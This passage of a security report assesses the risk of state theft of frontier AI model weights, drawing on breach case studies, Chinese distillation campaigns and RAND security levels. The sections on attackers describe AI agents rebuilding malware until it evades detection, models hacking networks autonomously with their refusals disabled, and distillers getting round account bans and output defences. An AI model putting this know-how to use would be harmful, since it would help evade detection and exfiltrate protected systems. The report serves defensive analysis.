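Multiplying the same chance year after year assumes that the years are independent and the odds are known, and neither is true. A lab does not know its own p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 39 per cent, and stays the same every year. The average is 20 per cent, but the five-year chance of theft is 48 per cent, not the 67 per cent that a known 20 per cent would give, because a lab that is really at 1 per cent will probably stay safe throughout. Years without a detected theft should raise the lab's confidence that its p is low, but only if it would have noticed a theft, and state hackers are good at avoiding notice.

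What happens in one year also changes the odds of a theft in the next. A failed attempt may alert the lab, which then repairs the flaw and looks for others. For this reason, Banerjee suggests in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that attackers might get only "one chance", though he would not be surprised if they got many. But an intruder who stays undetected keeps their foothold into the next year, as happened in some recent state intrusions, and makes the later attempt from inside the network.

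The risk that at least one lab loses its weights is higher than the risk for any single lab, and a state that wants a frontier model may not care which lab it comes from. If three labs each face a 5 per cent risk a year, the chance that at least one loses its weights within five years is 54 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for each lab alone. The 54 per cent figure again assumes independence. If the three rely on the same cloud provider or the same piece of software, one flaw could expose them all at once, so thefts would be more likely to happen together and the chance of at least one would be lower.

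### AI on the attackers' side

All these examples take p as given, but AI is changing it quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's engineers had designed the network against likely threats and had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network had done so only in April.

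The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards that make them refuse to hack, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave them a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The missing safeguards matter least for a state, because anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals. The missing security team matters more, since a lab hopes to catch intruders as they move through its network.

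The result therefore raises the chance that intruders gain a foothold and move on from it more than the chance that they get a copy of the weights past a lab that is watching its outgoing traffic. These models also cannot break into everything. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite".

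AI also makes it easier for attackers to recover when their malware is discovered. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had used Claude to automate much of its work, from writing malware to sorting stolen files. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and, if one detected it, modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

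This weakens one part of Maschmeyer's trilemma, because attackers no longer lose weeks of work when a defender identifies their malware. Anthropic says capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", evade new detections faster than defenders produce them. Rebuilding malware gets it past defences that recognise known malware, but it doesn't hide unusual behaviour, such as an account reading files it has never needed, and a cap on outgoing data still applies to unrecognised malware. Bahrami and colleagues think AI loosens the trilemma more generally, by letting attackers adapt to a target quickly without losing precision. They leave open whether it removes the trade-off or only reduces it.

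In RAND's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (July 2026), Michael Sulmeyer observes that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Attackers could not predict the results confidently, had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and could not assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Of these limits, he thinks the shortage of experts has mattered most, and he expects AI agents to ease it the most. He is writing about strategic attacks, not theft, but the same shortage explains why even leading states can mount only a handful of OC5 operations a year. If agents do more of the expert work, a lab that is not a top target for any state could face attacks of a quality that states once saved for their highest priorities.

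CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (spring 2026) was more sceptical. It argued that AI had only refined what states such as Russia and China could already do and that moderately capable groups gained most. The Zero Energy result has made part of that argument out of date, but reports from real incidents still fit it fairly well. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the discovery of software flaws. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, but none of the weaknesses involved were new.

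### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, and repaired 68 per cent. Bahrami and colleagues also describe how Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the database software SQLite that was known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Detection and repair together took 48 hours.

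Large software projects now routinely work this way. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser (Wired-Gov, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, 2026). The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Each patch closes a way into every organisation that installs it, including the labs.

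Bahrami and colleagues nevertheless expect attackers to benefit first, for three reasons. Attackers need only one path in, while defenders have to guard every path. Attackers can run AI without restrictions or audits, while rules on purchasing and compliance slow defenders down. And institutions have not yet worked out how to defend themselves with AI.

A lab must guard every path into its network, as any defender must, though this applies less to the few machines that hold its weights than to the network as a whole. Slow adoption of security tools affects a lab much less. A hospital may wait years for a tool that a frontier lab can build in-house, and the lab has its newest model before any customer does. Anthropic, for instance, gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations when it announced the model in April 2026. A lab can use such a model to attack its own network and fix the flaws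 it finds before outsiders have anything comparable.

This advantage lowers p only while the lab keeps using it. The 35 per cent ceiling in the table requires defenders to gain on attackers every year. If they only keep pace, p stays the same and the total keeps rising.

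## Volt Typhoon and the Microsoft breaches: state access that lasted

The probabilities in the last section were invented, but real intrusions give some idea of what sensible ones might look like. Few breaches have a detailed public record. Two exceptions are the Chinese group Volt Typhoon's campaign against American infrastructure and the breaches of Microsoft by Chinese and then Russian state hackers within a year. Microsoft is the closer match to a frontier lab because it is a large, well-funded technology company with many security specialists.

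### Five years inside American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's campaign from mid-2021 to the present and lists victims in communications, utilities, transport, construction, government and education, on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases.

*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* is the fullest official account of Volt Typhoon. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued the advisory in February 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and allied governments. Some of the victims were small organisations with weak security that served larger ones or important places. In some networks the agencies found signs that the group had kept a foothold for at least five years. Those intrusions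 must have begun unnoticed by early 2019, two years before the date usually given for the start of the campaign.

The group usually got in through a flaw in equipment that faces the internet, such as a firewall. In one case the victim had not installed a patch. The intruders then stole an administrator's password and used that account. They installed very little malware and instead typed commands into tools that come with Windows, a method called living off the land, so antivirus software had little to detect. They also deleted selected log entries and may have worked only during the victims' office hours.

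Once Volt Typhoon had working passwords, it did little except renew them. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. It took hardly any other data, which is unusual for spies, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. At one victim, it had reached a control system and could have reached a second.

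At another victim, Volt Typhoon extracted the record of successful logins, apparently to learn who normally signs in and when. A lab that monitors for unusual behaviour should expect some intruders to learn what is normal first. Such knowledge would be less useful to someone stealing model weights if no staff ever copied the full weights, because there would be no normal copying to imitate.

### The takedowns and what replaced them

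Volt Typhoon disguised its traffic by sending it through hijacked home and small-office routers, which formed the KV botnet. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and cut their links to the botnet. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, restarting a router undid the protection against reinfection, and most of the routers were too old to receive security updates. Three months later the NSA's outgoing head of cybersecurity, Rob Joyce, said investigators were still finding victims, according to The Record's *US is still chasing down pieces of Chinese hacking operation*.

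The takedown did lasting damage to the part of the botnet that carried the hackers' data. But a sister network called JDY, which searches the internet for vulnerable machines, fell to about 650 devices in January 2024 and had more than 1,500 by June 2026. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations. These figures come from *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen. In April 2026 CISA and its foreign partners still named Volt Typhoon among the groups hiding behind hijacked devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

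Volt Typhoon had meanwhile changed its method, leaving the FBI no fixed network to take down. Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026), published in October, describes how the group hid behind rapidly changing chains of hijacked devices while it exploited unknown flaws in the central consoles companies use to manage their networks. The hackers had worked this way since late 2023. Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (2026) reports that they could build a new chain in under two minutes, used it for about four hours on average, and then cleaned up after themselves.

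Black Lotus Labs warned hundreds of victims, including telecoms providers, defence contractors, universities and water and energy companies, and its lead researcher cautioned that this was not a full count. Unnamed sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the victims also included Energy Department facilities. The two-minute rebuild supports officials' description of the group as highly sophisticated, a claim they had made for years with few supporting details, as Zetter (2026) points out in *Silent Train*.

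Some American officials have claimed more success than this record suggests. Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference in 2025 that the hackers had "really failed" to stay quietly inside American networks, according to The Record's *NSA*. Silent Train was already running when she spoke, so her claim can hold at most for the networks that defenders had searched. Brett Leatherman of the FBI made the narrower claim at the same event that publicity had forced the hackers to abandon methods that used to work. This fits the evidence better, since Kapko reports that the group relied more heavily on Silent Train after the takedown, and rebuilding its disguise every few hours must take effort.

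By September 2026 the United States had disrupted three Chinese hacking networks of this kind. Before being disrupted, KV had run for nearly two years and Raptor Train for more than four. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, calls this a "discover, disrupt, rebuild, and hack cycle".

Deterrence has done no better. In August 2024 David Frederick, the NSA's assistant deputy director for China, said he had no good answer for how the United States would deter the group, according to Breaking Defense's *NSA’s China specialist* (2024). At a meeting that December, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which most of the Americans present took as a tacit admission, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. Dale Peterson's *All Sides Accept Some Level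 Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure* presents the campaign as a cyber fait accompli, because the United States at first did not know of it and then did not want to escalate. The constant attempts and the weakness of threats against them both fit the predictions of cyber persistence theory well.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email on Microsoft's servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, reconstructed the intrusion in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

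The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key so that other servers can tell it is genuine. Anyone with the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. This key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to access essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, including corporate and government mailboxes.

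Storm-0558 used this power selectively, entering mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, a month after the first known access. It had paid extra for a log of access to individual messages, and its staff had written an alert to monitor it. The alert had given false alarms before, but this time staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft, which ran the servers and had made the key the hackers used, had not noticed the intrusion. It cancelled the key on 24 June, and almost immediately the hackers began sending phishing emails to regain access to the mailboxes.

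Nine months later Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, although it had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole it when it was made. In September 2023 the company said the group had probably taken the key from a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

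Microsoft suspects that the key theft is connected to an earlier break-in. In 2020 it bought the networking company Affirmed Networks and gave one of its engineers a corporate network login, not knowing that Storm-0558 already controlled the engineer's device. Between April and August 2021 the group used this access to look for documents about how Microsoft manages identities. If the group took the key then, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

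The board found mundane failures and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process led to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff when a key was too old. Other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

The Storm-0558 breach also offers some support for persistent engagement. An earlier disruption of the group's better-hidden infrastructure did not prevent the theft, but Microsoft believes it forced the group to use simpler servers, which were easier to identify once the investigation began.

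### Midnight Blizzard and the forgotten test account

Microsoft itself detected the next intrusion, on 12 January 2024. It said that Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds operation, had broken in about seven weeks earlier, in late November. The hackers used password spraying, trying a few common passwords on a great many accounts until one worked. That account was an old one used for testing and had no second login step, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024). Its permissions still let the hackers into the mailboxes of some of Microsoft's senior leaders. They copied some emails and documents, according to TonyRedmond's *Microsoft Attacked by Russian Nation State Actor* (2024).

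After the intrusion was detected, the hackers used what they had found in the emails to try to get further, Microsoft reported in a March update that Dissent (2024) reposted as *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*. They had reached some of its source code repositories and internal systems, but Microsoft had found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

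The hackers got from a neglected test account to source code through email. A lab that carefully protects the machines holding its weights could still be vulnerable to the same route if an engineer had once emailed a colleague the password to one of those machines.

### Footholds, and the intrusions nobody hears about

State hackers had access to Microsoft's systems on three known occasions in under three years. Microsoft has identified two entry points, an engineer's device and a test account, and neither required an extraordinary operation. More recent victims include agencies that specialize in secrecy. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported on 4 December that US officials believe hackers used an AI-powered framework called ARTEX in recent intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

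The board found that Microsoft was careless, and a younger company with fewer old systems can avoid some of its mistakes, such as failing to retire keys on time. But a frontier lab also hires quickly, buys other companies and rents servers from cloud providers, and the board warned that an attacker who compromises a cloud provider can soon threaten the provider's customers. A frontier lab should therefore plan on an attacker gaining a foothold at some point.

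The cases do not show how often attacks succeed, because an intrusion becomes public only if the hackers get in and someone finds out and discloses it. Successful defences rarely make the news, which makes attackers look better than they are, but undetected thefts are also missing from the record, which has the opposite effect. Suppose hackers attack 100 companies and get into 40, and ten of the victims find out and say so. The public could see the same ten intrusions if the hackers had attacked 1,000 companies and got into 12, or attacked 100 and got into all of them.

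There are some hints of how much state intrusion goes unseen. Industry researchers link Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a Chinese campaign that began in 2009 and hit more than two dozen companies. Google was the only one to confirm it was a victim and publicly blame China. General Timothy Haugh, then director of the NSA, said his agency had not seen the recent Chinese intrusions into American telecoms networks until Microsoft raised the alarm, according to The Cipher Brief's *NSA Director*. The start date of the 2023 email theft is also uncertain, because logs were usually kept for only 30 days.

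Of the 22 organisations whose email was stolen, the State Department raised the alarm, and Microsoft then identified the other 21. As a rough estimate, if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing, the theft would have gone unnoticed about a third of the time. Stealing one lab's weights involves a single victim, so at the same 5 per cent it would go unnoticed 95 per cent of the time. A lab watching its own machines should do much better than customers who depended on Microsoft's logs, but Microsoft was also watching its own machines and learned of the theft from the State Department.

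### Access that a defender can remove

Volt Typhoon's footholds are valuable only if they last until a crisis. A water company that finds the intruders in the fifth year can still take away most of what they worked for by removing them and changing every password. Removing intruders from an AI lab does not undo the theft of weights they have already copied.

Microsoft could revoke the stolen signing key, which made the thief's copy useless, but the theft of the 60,000 emails could not be undone. Stolen model weights are like the emails, because the thief's copy will still run even if the lab changes its passwords and withdraws the model from sale.

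The speed of detection therefore matters far more for weights. Sending 2 terabytes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, and none of the defenders in these cases detected the intrusion nearly that fast. The egress limit in the earlier example stretched the theft of a compressed copy to between 20 and 125 days. With that limit, detection after a month, as at the State Department, or seven weeks, as at Microsoft, might have been soon enough, but detection after five years would have been too late.

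The public record does not show that any of these intruders faced a barrier of that kind. A signing key is a few lines of text, so an egress limit would not have slowed its theft. The board compared such keys to crown jewels, which makes this theft the closest parallel in these cases to the theft of model weights. But Microsoft could not establish how the hackers obtained the key, so a lab cannot learn from the case whether they beat a strong defence or found a copy that someone had left in the wrong place.

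## Chinese distillation campaigns: extracting capability without breaking in

The hackers in the Microsoft and Volt Typhoon cases had to get past someone's security. A company that wants a frontier model's capabilities can get them more easily by becoming a customer and distilling the model from its answers. The US government says Chinese companies have been doing this to American models, on an industrial scale, for about two years.

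### What the agencies and Anthropic report

The main official account is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory dated 8 September. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

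According to the agencies, the companies send requests directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers whose systems hide the user's identity. They also use a grey market of proxy services, known as transfer stations, to get around the labs' restrictions on customers in China. Some buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When a lab blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another.

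The agencies think this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a limited claim, since officials can know about a campaign without ordering or paying for it.

Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but it could not have done so in the stated period.

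Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published much larger numbers for its own models alone. Its September threat report attributes campaigns since February to seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
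| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service offering only Anthropic and OpenAI models, apparently to collect its users' exchanges. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training.

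Anthropic's counts have risen quickly. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. In June, the company told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September count for Alibaba is more than five times the June figure. The campaign probably grew, but Anthropic may also have become better at tracing accounts to their owners. Outsiders can't check the figures. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has asked Washington to penalise them.

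China rejects the charge. A few weeks before planned talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic and the agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate method, but they object to the fake accounts, the scale and the breach of the labs' terms.

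The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted similar allegations in 2025, though American companies have since renewed them.

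### How well persistence theory describes it

Each exchange in a distillation campaign is an ordinary question and answer, and no government would retaliate over one, but a hundred million of them may noticeably improve a rival's model. The lab cannot take the answers back. Cyber persistence theory predicts this kind of cumulative gain through exploitation.

The campaigns also resumed after each block, as the theory would predict. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Official warnings were little more effective. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China-based firms of industrial-scale campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A commentary in Lawfare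 expressed doubt that the government's plan would frighten Chinese labs. Anthropic says Alibaba carried on, according to *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026).

The theory fits less well in other respects. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett explain why states persist, but the distillers are companies with products to sell, and the agencies allege only that the government knew. Companies may also be easier to deter than intelligence services. Alibaba's shares fell 4.8 per cent in Hong Kong after Anthropic's accusation, and a company that sells abroad has much to lose from the blacklisting that the US Senate was considering in June. The campaigns continued after a memo, but that is poor evidence of whether they would continue under serious penalties.

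Much of the access was also for sale, and someone who buys a subscription and breaks its terms exploits the lab's business model rather than a flaw in its network. Anthropic says the proxy services also used stolen credit cards and login keys, which is plainly criminal. Either way, the lab is in a stronger position than Volt Typhoon's victims because it can study the traffic and refuse service.

The lab may also learn something about the other side. Anthropic found that Moonshot had relayed a request to Claude from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who wanted to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. DeepSeek relayed requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

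### What a distiller gets

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, while a distiller has only examples of its output and needs a model of its own, chips and engineers to make use of them. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios said that copies made this way do not match the full abilities of the originals, and he doubted that the copies' abilities would last as labs got better at blocking distillation.

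Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues help show how useful the examples are. They compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for correct ones. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone improved the model more than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the result may not carry over to a frontier lab. If it does, distillation gives a company a better starting point for its own training. The agencies' "critical core" would then leave out the company's own training, and Beijing's talk of self-reliance would leave out the help from distillation.

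Distillation works only on models that customers can use. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. A thief inside the lab's network, however, could take an unreleased model.

A stolen model keeps its refusals until someone removes them, but according to Anthropic, a distilled model does not inherit them. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges collected to train it contain little about those subjects.

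### Defences against distillation

Current models write out their reasoning before answering. This text is valuable training material because it contains the steps as well as the result, so Anthropic shows customers a summary instead. It has also begun to paraphrase the text a model writes between tool calls, such as running a program or opening a file. A smaller model rewrites passages of 50 to 500 tokens more briefly.

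Anthropic tested these measures for its August risk report by training models on transcripts from its own service. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the defences clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion. As thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, they also disadvantage honest customers, who can see less of what the model is doing.

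Javaheri and colleagues give a reason to doubt even the clear reductions. Anthropic measured the copies straight after distillation, whereas a real competitor would keep training them. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, they found that models trained with the help of the summaries at first did worse than models trained on the full reasoning, but performed about equally after reinforcement learning. They did not test coding, hacking or the paraphrasing of text between tool calls, so Anthropic's results in those areas may hold up better.

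The volume of data makes this harder. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 transcripts and leads to a real improvement on high-risk tests. If Anthropic had blocked 99 per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 million would still have got through. Even at 100 exchanges per transcript, that is 15,000 transcripts.

The agencies recommend that labs watch for suspicious usage, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage, and share what they find with other labs, cloud providers and resellers. They also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Javaheri and colleagues tested one technique that distorts a model's output to spoil it as training data. Mild distortion no longer had an effect once the copied model had gone through reinforcement learning. Heavy distortion did lasting damage, but it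 also ruined the answers. A lab could still use heavy distortion against suspected distillers alone, provided that it rarely suspected the wrong customer. The agencies add that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers to detect such tampering.

Refusing a whole category of requests has worked at least once. Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards block many hacking requests, and eventually gave up. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A lab can refuse most hacking questions and keep most of its customers, but it could not keep them if it refused most questions about mathematics or ordinary programming.

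For general abilities, Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in detecting patterns across many requests. They think labs mostly find these patterns in hindsight, because distillers spread their requests over many accounts and locations. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to verify their identity, and tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

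### What this means for guarding the weights

Securing a model's weights achieves less if rivals can copy much of its ability from its answers. The benefit of weight security is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by what the thief would gain beyond what it could get anyway. If distillation already gives a rival half of what it would gain from stealing the weights, each percentage point off the chance of theft is worth half as much.

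Distillation may also shorten the time during which a model is worth stealing. Several of the accused companies publish the weights of their models, so a successful campaign helps open models catch up. In the earlier example, a model with an eight-month lead over open models had a 14 per cent chance of being stolen while it was still ahead. If distillation cut the lead to four months, the chance would fall to 7 per cent.

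This argument is weaker for unreleased models, which distillers cannot query. It is also incomplete for released ones, because someone who stole the weights could run the model privately, read its full reasoning and generate as many examples as they liked. The lab would have no account to ban, so a single theft would defeat all the defences against distillation. A lab could reasonably accept a little more risk with an older model that anyone can query, and spend the savings on guarding the newest one.

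According to rud.is's summary of Anthropic's risk report, however, identity checks, limits on private use and distillation defences make stealing the weights relatively more attractive, because they make it harder to get at the model's abilities without its safeguards.

The logic is sound, but its effect depends on who has lost access. A company that bought subscriptions through a proxy probably can't steal a well-guarded model. In the cases Anthropic describes, blocked companies switched to other accounts or less protected models, which was easier than theft. But Anthropic was likely to see only those moves, since a theft might leave no trace in its customer records.

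A government is the more likely thief. An intelligence service may already want the weights for its own purposes, whatever happens to the proxies. If it also wants to help its country's AI companies, the loss of their cheapest source of capability would give it another reason to steal them. If this raised the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 6 per cent, the five-year chance would rise from 23 to 27 per cent. That increase would be a reason to strengthen the protection of the weights before closing the other routes, especially if the lab closes several of them at once. It would be a poor reason to leave distillation unchecked, because capability is already leaking that way.

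## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard: weight security built to resist a state

An intelligence service that wants a lab's weights will keep trying after the lab closes some proxy accounts. RAND's 2024 report sets out what a lab would need to stop such a service, and two designs from 2026 are attempts to work out what the report's highest level, SL5, would mean for a real data centre.

### How RAND matched defences to attackers

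The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security officials and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and searched the published record of intrusions. They identified 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Most of the methods had been used in a documented case. They also included a few that several experts knew from unpublished cases, and some new attacks specific to AI that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

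The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating describes one operation against an ordinary technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain, so a 5 does not mean theft is likely. The published ratings are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average.

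RAND used the ratings to assign each defence to a security level. Defences against methods that are feasible only for states first appear at SL4 or SL5. Eight of the 38 methods are of this kind, so a lab that prepares only for criminals and disgruntled employees may be undefended against all eight.

The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about the strongest states, and about wiretaps, supply-chain attacks and the recruitment of staff, which few people outside intelligence services have seen first-hand. The ratings are therefore least certain for the attackers that a frontier lab most needs to understand. RAND thinks the ratings are probably too low, because states likely have methods that outside experts have never heard of.

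### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

SL1 and SL2 are mostly practices that any careful company might follow. At SL2 the lab keeps its weights only on servers, encrypts them and logs access. But SL2 does not protect against insiders, or an outsider who has taken over an insider's account. Each higher level adds to the measures below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Central storage on dedicated machines | Isolated storage with few means of communication | A completely separate network, except for models in production |
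| How staff reach them | Only through software that makes copying difficult | Specialised hardware for every outside connection | Supervision of everyone with access |
| Data going out | Monitoring for unusual behaviour | A cap on output, enforced by hardware | Rules that stop even approved staff from taking out large amounts |
| Hardware and suppliers | Security-minded purchasing | Audits of hardware; encryption of weights while in use | Mathematical proof that key components work; only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
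| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

From SL3 upwards, RAND tells labs to assume that attackers already have access or abilities that nobody expected. At SL2, a spy who has stolen a researcher's login may be able to open the weights file, because the researcher could. At SL3, the researcher works through a program that runs the model but offers no way to read out the file, so the spy can do little more than ask the model questions.

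At SL4 the lab also stops relying on software for its most important protections. A state may know of a flaw in any program, and an intruder who takes over the machine that limits outgoing traffic can turn the limit off. If the limit is built into the hardware, the intruder would have to go to the building to change it. RAND also wants confidential computing at this level, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only in a protected area that the machine's administrator cannot read. An intruder with administrator access would therefore find only encrypted data.

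The rising number of layers matters because an attacker has to beat all of them. If an attacker had an even chance against each layer, the chance of getting through two would be 25 per cent, four about 6 per cent, and eight about 0.4 per cent. This calculation only works if beating one layer doesn't help with the next. If all eight layers accepted the same administrator's password, an attacker who stole it could get through every one.

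In 2024 RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". A lab could lock away weights that nobody was using, but customers have to reach a model on sale over the internet, and RAND did not think existing products could protect a connected system from a determined state. It wanted a device for running models that would work like a hardware security module, which is a sealed device that uses a secret key without revealing it. Confidential computing for AI was not ready for production, and RAND expected labs to need help from national security agencies to implement all the measures.

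### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include decision-makers from AI labs, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip providers. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues completed version 0.1 of the task force's standard, which covers only what a lab has to start on years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

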